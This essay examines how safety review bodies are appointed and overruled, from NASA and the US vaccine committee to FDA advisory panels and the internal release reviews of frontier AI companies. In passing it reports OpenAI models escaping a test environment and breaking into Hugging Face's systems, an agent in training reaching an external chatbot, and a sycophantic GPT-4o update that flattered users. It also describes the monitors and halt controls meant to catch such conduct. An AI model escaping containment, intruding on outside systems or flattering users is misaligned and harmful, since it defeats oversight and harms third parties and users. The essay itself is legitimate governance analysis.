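Discovery flew in July and returned safely. If it had been lost, investigators would have had a signed record of NASA overruling its two most senior safety officials, and the case would probably be as well known as Challenger. The safe return does not prove the two men wrong, just as Starliner's landing proves little. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that they had accepted Griffin's decision because the crew could shelter at the space station and wait for a rescue flight if foam damaged the shuttle.

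Suppose engineers object before 30 of every 100 launches, all 100 go ahead, and two end in disaster, both after objections. Anyone who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning before each one, but 28 of the 30 launches that drew objections ended safely. The objections may still have been worth hearing, since about 7% of those launches failed and none of the others did. However, even if objections had nothing to do with danger, there would be about a 9% chance that both disasters came after objections.

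Investigators also search much harder for warnings after an accident. The Rogers Commission took sworn testimony about a single evening, and nobody does that for a flight that lands safely. NASA could partly correct for this by using its records of formal dissents to compare flights that went ahead over an objection with flights that had none. That comparison would still miss concerns like Boisjoly's, which never reached the people who made the final decision because his company's managers overruled him.

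## Who appoints the members and who can overrule them

When NASA's two most senior safety officials voted against flying Discovery in 2006, the administrator could fly it anyway. Everyone involved in an override like that knows it has happened. An authority can also get the answer it wants by choosing who sits on the body, which is harder to notice because it then appears to be following expert advice.

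### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Its members vote in public, and the director of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can adopt, change or reject the result. Although the committee only advises, insurers must cover a vaccine if the committee recommends it and the CDC adopts the recommendation.

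On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and named the first replacements two days later. Kennedy, a long-time anti-vaccine activist, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a rubber stamp. He cited a 1997 vote on a rotavirus vaccine that its maker later withdrew over safety concerns. Four of the eight members who voted had ties to companies developing rival vaccines.

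His department also gave a reason unrelated to money. Thirteen of the 17 members had joined in 2024, under the previous president, so without dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

Critics replied that the committee had already dealt with most of its conflicts. Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 that the share of members disclosing a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, though the figure depends on members' honesty. On a committee of 17, 5% is about one person, whom Kennedy could have removed or barred from particular votes. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, also reported in *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* that Kennedy had made millions of dollars working with lawyers who were suing a vaccine manufacturer.

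### Advice before and after the change

The new committee soon voted on several subjects the old one had covered. "Individual decision" in the table means that patients or parents decide after talking to a health professional, whereas under a routine recommendation the default is to vaccinate.

| Question | Earlier advice | New committee's vote |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine from six months of age | Everyone, 11–0 (June 2024) | Individual decision, 12–0 (September 2025) |
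| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth, if the mother tests negative | All newborns | Individual decision, 8–3 (December 2025) |
| Combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine under age four | Permitted | Advised against, 8–3 with one abstention (September 2025) |
| Flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | Permitted | Advised against, 5–1 with one abstention (June 2025) |

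The clearest comparison is on COVID-19 vaccination, where the two panels reached different conclusions, both unanimously. CDC's *Readout of Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Meeting* (2024) records the 11–0 vote, and Drug Topics' *ACIP Recommends Shared Decision-Making for COVID-19 Vaccination* (2025) records the 12–0 vote 15 months later.

Some of that change would probably have happened anyway. By April 2025, about three quarters of the old committee's COVID-19 working group favoured limiting the recommendation to people at higher risk. The new committee went further and dropped the routine recommendation even for adults over 65, according to Consultant360's *What Clinicians Need to Know About ACIP's September 2025 Meeting* (2025).

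The evidence on hepatitis B had changed much less. Fierce Pharma's *CDC's ACIP votes to change longstanding hepatitis B vaccine guidance for newborns* dates the original recommendation to 1991 and reports that infections among adolescents have since fallen by 99%. In September 2025 the new committee put off a vote on changing the recommendation, partly because it had too little new evidence, but it voted for the change in December. Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth* reports that several members considered the babies affected low-risk and thought parents had a right to decide. Some also said that safety data were limited, although dozens of studies had found the vaccine safe. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that the committee had focused on a single study.

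This dispute is partly about values, because someone could accept every one of those studies and still think that parents should choose. On the factual questions, the old panel's position had far more evidence behind it.

### What the change of panel shows

The replacement is good evidence that the choice of members can reverse a body's advice. The whole membership changed at once, but this was not a true natural experiment, because Kennedy had strong opinions about vaccines when he picked the new members. Comparing the old and new panels therefore shows what happens when an authority with a known aim chooses the members. It can't separate the effects of the new members' expertise, their earlier opinions and any loyalty they felt to Kennedy.

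Their opinions were different. AJMC (2026) reports that critics complained that one appointee had claimed, without evidence, that COVID-19 vaccines cause miscarriages. Kennedy also changed the committee's procedure by removing some medical societies, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that examine evidence before each meeting.

The new members sometimes disagreed. They split evenly on whether states should require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines, and the chair's vote defeated the proposal. Readers cannot tell from the vote counts which panel gave better advice. Judging that would take years of data on infections and side effects, and a court suspended three sets of the new committee's votes before much data could accumulate.

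### The court ruling and its aftermath

Medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge found that they were likely to prove the new appointments unlawful (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it performs. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two who had just joined and whom he assumed were qualified.

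He also compared the old and new ways of choosing members. The old process took about two years. Officials invited nominations widely, including from 30 medical and public health organisations. Candidates submitted references and conflict-of-interest forms, which a steering committee reviewed. Kennedy's process took less than four months, even by the most generous estimate, and the government did not explain why it abandoned the usual steps.

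Murphy blocked 13 of the 15 appointments. He also blocked the CDC's January 2026 decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. The CDC had not consulted the committee, even though Kennedy had already chosen its members. An authority that controls a body's membership may still find it quicker to bypass the body.

A serious objection to the ruling is that a panel limited to people who spend their careers on vaccines will contain few critics, since most of them believe in vaccines. Murphy answered that the law requires balance within the relevant expert community, and that people outside it do not supply that balance. This is reasonable for a technical committee, but it gives existing experts a good deal of power over who counts as an expert.

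The government's lawyers made a narrower objection. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued that a court should block only as many appointments as it takes to restore balance. Murphy had identified nine members as lacking expertise, but he blocked 13 appointments because he thought the whole process was tainted. Blocking them left the committee without a quorum.

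The government appealed only against the block on appointments. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, the chief judge of the appeals court said it was hard to know precisely what harm the block was meant to address, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The committee had not met since the March ruling, and the government's lawyer said any new appointments might be blocked too. In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reported that the committee still could not meet. The health department was accepting nominations until December 31. The 17 dismissed members have not returned.

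The dispute has left gaps in the advice. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, gives the example of a newly approved flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but these do not trigger insurance coverage the way the committee's do.

The government has also changed the rules that Murphy relied on. In December 2025 it dropped a regulation requiring advisory committees to have a written plan for balanced membership. A new charter in June 2026 redefined the qualifications for serving on the vaccine committee and widened its work to other ways of preventing disease. The health department told CIDRAP that the charter clarifies the committee's role. Opponents said it was an attempt to make the appointments look better on paper. A requirement for expert members gives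 a body little protection if the person who appoints them can rewrite the requirement.

### Invited expert panels at the FDA

In 2025 the FDA also began convening "expert panels", roundtable discussions among specialists it invites, and it held five that year. GAO reports that FDA officials say the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels. If they are right, nobody can challenge the choice of panellists under the balance requirement that Murphy enforced.

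Most of what is known about the balance of these panels comes from complaints about particular meetings. In July 2025 a panel discussed the use of SSRI antidepressants during pregnancy. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced" and said that only one of its ten members had spoken about the importance of these drugs. Another panel that month discussed hormone treatment for menopause, and most of its members wanted the FDA to weaken the warnings on the label. In November, without first consulting an advisory committee, the FDA announced that it would remove the strongest warnings.

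An agency that picks a one-sided panel learns little from the panel's agreement. The FDA may still have been right about the hormones, since many specialists had long considered the warnings too broad. Roundtables are quick to arrange and suit the broad questions that Robert Califf wanted advisory committees to spend more time on.

### How often the FDA overrides its committees

The FDA and its advisory committees usually agree, though two large studies differ on whether the agency tends to be stricter or more lenient when they disagree. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases.

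*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) examined votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of them. The results for first approvals of new drugs were lopsided.

| Committee's vote | FDA approved | FDA did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| In favour (147 votes) | 142 (97%) | 5 (3%) |
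| Against (60 votes) | 20 (33%) | 40 (67%) |

Here the FDA was more lenient than its committee in 20 of 25 disagreements. The two studies covered different years and sets of decisions, and when they recorded the outcome may also matter. Suppose a committee supports a drug, but the FDA turns it down and asks for another trial, and the company wins approval three years later. A researcher who looks only at the first decision will record a strict override, while one who waits will record agreement. Daval and colleagues followed decisions until late 2022, which gave many companies time to try again.

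Not all of the 20 approvals after a negative vote were overrides in the ordinary sense. As Lurie points out, the FDA and a committee can differ because new data arrived after the meeting. The figures still suggest that the FDA is much less likely to follow a negative vote than a positive one. This matters for AI releases because the main purpose of reviewing a release is to be able to stop it.

The FDA also decides which drugs to send to a committee. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on human drugs in 2012, but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An agency that expects unwelcome advice from a committee can avoid overriding it by not consulting one, and override statistics omit such cases.

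### The approval of aducanumab

The best-known override concerned Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The company stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. It then examined fuller data and found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether it could treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June.

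The FDA approved aducanumab for a reason it had not asked the committee to consider. The drug clears amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain, and the FDA judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It could therefore use accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit.

Three committee members resigned over the override. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history." He also co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study, which counted such overrides.

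Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had worked closely with Biogen for months before the meeting. Lurie reports that the agency gave Biogen draft text from the agency's review, and that the two wrote a joint briefing document for the committee. Members normally receive separate documents, which lets them see where the agency and the applicant disagree. Even so, the joint document did not persuade this committee.

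Within weeks the FDA narrowed the approval to patients with mild disease. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so nobody knows for certain whether the FDA approved a drug that doesn't work. A later drug that also clears plaques, lecanemab, modestly slowed cognitive decline, and the same committee endorsed it 6–0 in 2023. That makes the FDA's argument about plaques look more reasonable than it did in 2021, though it does not show that aducanumab worked.

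The committee could not stop the approval, but its vote was public, so insurers, doctors and Congress could see that the agency's own advisers had found the evidence inadequate. Publicly overriding a review body may damage an authority more than it expects.

### Softening advice in anticipation

Members who expect to be overruled may change their advice to avoid it. Suppose a panel at an AI company thinks a model is unsafe. Blocking the release would prevent all the expected harm, but the panel sees only a 40% chance that the company's leaders would accept that advice. Restricting the release would prevent 60% of the harm, and the panel sees a 90% chance that the leaders would agree to it. Advising against release would then prevent 40% of the harm on average, while advising a restricted release would prevent 54% (0.9 × 60%), so even members who care only about safety have a reason to soften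 their advice.

The leaders would then appear to follow their panel nine times in ten, when in fact the panel was following the leaders. A low override rate, such as the one Daval and colleagues found, therefore does not show by itself whether the authority respects the body or the body has learned what the authority will accept.

The threat of dismissal could affect a member even earlier, before she raises a doubt. An override reverses one decision, but dismissal also ends her say in every later one, and her salary if she is an employee. She may keep quiet to save her influence for a more serious problem, and she may reason the same way at the next release.

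This reasoning is mostly conjecture for review bodies, and the closest evidence comes from courts. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. The election dates were fixed in advance, so the pattern is fairly good evidence that people adjust decisions to keep their posts. But the judges answered to voters, who may reward different things than an employer would.

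The aducanumab vote is evidence to the contrary. Members could see from the joint document that the agency's staff favoured the drug, yet none voted yes. They were outside experts with careers elsewhere, so losing a committee seat would have done them little harm. Employees who advise their own company's leaders, as OpenAI's internal safety advisers do, have much more to lose.

### Ways to protect a review body

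Fixed terms are meant to stop an authority from replacing everyone at once. If the 17 seats on the vaccine committee had four-year terms that ended at evenly spaced times, a new secretary could fill about four a year and would need just over two years to appoint a majority. But fixed terms also keep the previous authority's appointees in place. When one administration fills 13 seats in its final year, its successor can fairly complain, and a limit on how many seats anyone can fill in a year would address that complaint.

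Terms of office give members little protection if the appointing authority can dismiss them whenever it likes. A rule allowing removal only for cause, such as misconduct or an undeclared conflict, would have required Kennedy to justify each dismissal separately. But it would also protect members who are merely bad at the job. "Cause" needs a written definition, and someone other than the appointing authority has to apply it.

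Letting outsiders nominate members would widen the choice only if the authority had to pick from their list. The vaccine committee had an elaborate nomination process, but Kennedy ignored it until a court intervened. Nominators also have their own interests, and medical societies will tend to propose people who think as they do. Similarly, a company that asked only AI safety organisations for names would probably get a panel of critics, and one that asked only its investors would get proponents. A panel would be harder to capture if several groups with different interests each filled a fixed share of its seats.

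Requiring the authority to publish its reasons for an override is the least burdensome protection, and it leaves the authority free to decide. In the earlier example, if having to explain themselves in public made the leaders accept advice against release 60% of the time instead of 40%, the panel would prevent more harm by opposing release than by giving the softer advice, so it could say what it thought. Publication would also reveal whether the question had changed, as it did in the aducanumab case. Some of an AI company's reasons may contain security details, but the company could publish a summary and give the full version to an outside evaluator.

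Requiring an authority to explain why it overrode a review body does not help if the authority dismisses the critics first, because the body then gives no contrary advice to override. The duty to give reasons therefore has to cover dismissals, appointments and decisions not to consult the body. The case for also allowing members to be removed only for cause rests on reasoning and a few conspicuous disputes, since no study cited here compares similar bodies with and without these protections.

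## Who reviews releases inside frontier AI companies

At OpenAI, the person who decides whether to release a model also appoints the people who advise on that decision, much as the US health secretary appoints the vaccine committee. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can then stop the release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also leave the decision to their own people but divide authority over it differently.

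### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from different departments, reviews each covered release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them to keep experienced people in the group. Because terms are so short, a chief executive never has to dismiss a member who objects too often, since leadership can simply not reappoint them. The rules don't set the number of members or reserve a seat for anyone from outside the company.

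The group has no approval threshold either. Its chair, whom the chief executive chose, makes any final decision the group needs, so in principle the chair could recommend a release that every other member opposed. The quality of the group's advice therefore depends heavily on the chair. In the earlier example of a seven-member panel whose members are each right 70% of the time, a chair who ignored the others would wrongly back 30% of unsafe systems, compared with 12.6% under a majority vote. A chair who gave everyone's judgment equal weight would do as well as the majority.

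A review starts with a Capabilities Report, in which staff give the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The group decides whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, or asks for deeper research. A second report covers the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

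Formally, the developers carry the burden of proof, because the group should recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. But members must also try to keep their demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so they have to consider the company's convenience before giving advice. Leadership can then accept any remaining risk.

Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". This is a reasonable precaution, since a group that could delay a release indefinitely would have a veto that nobody gave it. Leaving the decision to one executive also makes it clear who is responsible and lets the company act quickly. But that executive can overrule good advice. Suppose the group wrongly backs 12.6% of unsafe systems, and leadership follows all its favourable advice but overrides one in ten of its objections. About 21%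 of unsafe systems would then be released.

The framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that often misled its users but could not cause harm on that scale would fall outside it, though OpenAI has other safety rules.

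OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If one company wrongly approves a release, reviewers at another could therefore apply a lower standard.

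### A framework that is out of date

OpenAI said in its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also said it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards for such a model. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026. That month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework still had no standard for safeguards at that level.

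In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. OpenAI also described new protections for training and testing Astra, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of all Astra's work with tools. The protections may have been good, but reviewers had no published standard to judge them against. A company that writes its standard after building its safeguards may also set the standard at whatever level those safeguards already reach.

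OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first, partly because it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The difference matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. OpenAI says in the document that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that it will keep using the older one where that framework goes beyond what the law requires.

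OpenAI's older and newer frameworks both let the company choose whether to use outside testers. Critics note that the older one commits OpenAI to working with them, whereas under the newer one it only "may" seek their input. But the older commitment applies only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants such testing and suitable testers are available, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

The newer framework adds another overseer. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which provides the company's models in the European Union, oversee the risks that European law covers. They and the nonprofit's safety committee must see any material change to the framework.

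### Who prepares the evidence

The Safety Advisory Group can only judge what staff bring to it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

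Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks. Specialists may assess their own subjects better than a general team would. But dividing the work could create a hidden profile, in which nobody sees how the separate weaknesses combine. Jain and the advisory group are well placed to prevent this by asking the specialists to compare findings.

### The nonprofit's safety committee

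In October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions, two of which directly concern releases.

The directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security, so they must disregard what a delay would cost shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

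This power is binding, unlike the advisory group's, but outsiders cannot tell how far it extends. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security decision, or released the board document that sets out the committee's authority. A narrow definition could mean that the committee rarely gets to use its veto.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee's requests for information had delayed models many times, in addition to the two delays it formally requested, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee may work much like a research ethics board, which changes or delays many more studies than it refuses. Kolter's testimony is first-hand, but he was describing his own committee, and the reasons for the delays are not public.

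The committee consists of part-time directors. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help with oversight. Without such help, the directors have to rely largely on the company's own account of its models.

Reviewers also have to hear about a problem in time. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about this or earlier incidents. If nobody did, the failure resembles the one before the Challenger disaster, when the launch director never heard the engineers' objections.

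### Two boards with mostly the same members

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to promote the business as company directors and restrain it as Foundation directors. The agreements require them to have annual training on these two duties, but training does not remove the conflict. Serving on both boards may also help directors spot problems that an outsider would miss, because they know the company well.

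The agreements required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only the nonprofit. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which seems to satisfy the requirement. He has access to the company's discussions but is not responsible for its business.

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano is closer to a genuine dissenter than to an assigned critic, because he held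 his views on AI risk long before he joined. But the committee has not published its voting rule, so it is unclear whether he and Kolter could stop a release if the other members disagreed.

The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at close to $200 billion. The committee's duty is to the mission alone, but a delay that reduced the company's value would also reduce the money the Foundation has for charity. Universities face a similar conflict when their ethics boards review research that brings in income.

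David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The campaign Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, suggests this may create conflicts of interest. A customer could benefit from early access to a better model but could also be harmed by an unsafe one. The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's powers would remain in place after a stock market listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

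### Reviews before each stage

Since November 2026, OpenAI has described its reviews as a series of checks. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new rules, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the Foundation's committee oversees them.

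The first review matters even if the company never releases the model, because once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and replays past coding tasks to see how it behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the monitoring alerts from internal use.

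A second review or an extra panel member adds much only if it brings new evidence. The alerts from internal use are valuable because they show how the model behaved on real work, but a model that behaves well with staff may still meet users who try to misuse it.

OpenAI also wants a form of review during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company called that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, and it was still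 writing a framework to formalise them.

Some of the company's monitoring rules already put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is the opposite of what happened at Thiokol, where uncertainty favoured the launch.

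Staff may not always act that quickly. On September 20, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have applied to that alert. Under the rules OpenAI described in November, work stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

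### Anthropic

Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic divided the decision between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. This gave the officer a formal part in the decision, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. But both worked for the company, and the policy did not explain what would happen if they disagreed.

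For a model that needed stronger safeguards, the two had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report, and any feedback from staff or outside experts before going ahead. The board and the Trust did not have to approve the release, so their main protection was the chance to object beforehand.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They therefore influence releases slowly, by changing who supervises the chief executive. They are more independent than anyone inside the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can take away their powers by changing the Trust's rules without their consent.

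Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic also asked internal teams to comment on its risk assessments and let staff report violations anonymously. Comments can expose a weak argument before anyone acts on it, but only if the people who know about the weakness see the assessment. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of the danger from its models as a whole. Critics who review these reports can challenge assumptions that every release shares, but a report written months earlier may be less useful for judging a new model.

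### Google DeepMind and other companies

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide council on trust and safety compliance. If a model reached a capability level the framework treated as dangerous, the company could make it generally available only after a governance body found the safety case adequate.

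This was a firmer rule than OpenAI's aspiration, though it applied to releases, not training. Its value depends on who judges the safety case. The framework did not specify which council would decide, how its members would vote or what would happen if two councils disagreed.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also published frameworks in February 2025, and all three left release decisions to senior executives. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of dishonest answers on a test. A fixed limit leaves executives less room to argue for a model they favour, but a model can pass the test and still be dangerous in ways the test does not measure.

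The table compares the main bodies. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their 2025 rules.

| | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic: chief executive and safety officer | Google DeepMind: councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Company leaders | Part-time Foundation directors | Two company officers | Full list not published |
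| **Who appoints them** | Chief executive or delegate | Foundation board | Board appoints the chief executive | Not published |
| **Approval rule** | Chair settles the group's advice | Not published | The two decide together | Not published |
| **Who can overrule** | Chief executive or delegate; the board | Not published | Board | Not published |
| **Independent members** | None required | Two serve only on the Foundation's board | None | Not published |
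| **Publication of dissent** | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Disagreement inside the company

OpenAI keeps an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. The company also promises to publish its own reasons for major releases, with sensitive details removed. But it does not have to reveal that members disagreed or that leadership rejected their advice, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the company overrides its advisers. Researchers have been able to calculate this for the FDA.

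There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a detailed objection might reveal how to misuse the model, and members may speak more freely if nobody will quote them. OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by publishing only the number of members who disagreed and a short summary of why. In a related process, any OpenAI employee can already propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the advisory group settles any disagreement about publishing it.

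Employees may still be afraid to object. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three then wrote to the advisory group, the Foundation's committee and another body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had acted within the company's working norms, and that staff could disagree openly and consult outside safety organisations until the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak.

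This account comes from three people in a dispute with their former employer, and OpenAI may have had reasons for the dismissals unrelated to their views on safety. They also could not measure how widespread the fear was. But whatever the reasons, if colleagues believe they might lose their jobs for objecting, the advisory group could receive fewer warnings during a release review, and its members could mistake the silence for agreement.

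## What the record of AI release decisions shows

Fear of objecting matters most where objections can change decisions. A few episodes since 2025 show how often objections have done so at OpenAI, though the company has rarely disclosed who took part. Much less is public about its competitors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

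Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had internal experts spend time with the model and gave it to a small number of users. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a launch, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

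The trial could hardly have caught the fault, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was judging the update partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win. The testers had a different kind of evidence, but they could not quantify it, just as Thiokol's engineers could not quantify theirs before the Challenger launch.

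Professional testers must often feel that something is slightly off about a new version, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt this about updates that turned out well. It is therefore hard to judge from this one case how reliable their warnings are. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers are uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 25% of the good ones. Only about a quarter of their warnings would be right. Even so, a delay after each warning would make sense if releasing a bad update did more than about three times as much harm as delaying a good one.

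OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision, or say how many testers had doubts or whether its Safety Advisory Group saw the update. It did promise to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions.

### The delays requested by the board committee

The best evidence that a review body has changed OpenAI's release dates is Zico Kolter's testimony about the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee "sort of formally requested" two delays and that its requests for data caused many others.

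Requesting data is an easy way to object because it does not require claiming that the model is unsafe. It also puts the burden on the company, which must produce the data before the review can finish.

Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company did not mind. A delay that OpenAI's leaders badly wanted to avoid would be a better test, but the public does not know whether there has been one. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the models changed in the meantime, so it is unclear whether the delays made the releases safer.

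Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation, which is an odd description of a body that can stop a release. But he was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down the committee.

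The committee can delay a release only if it knows about it beforehand. California Insider reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the company had released ChatGPT without first informing the board. The directors could not have objected to that launch beforehand, whatever their views.

### What the review bodies heard before July 2026

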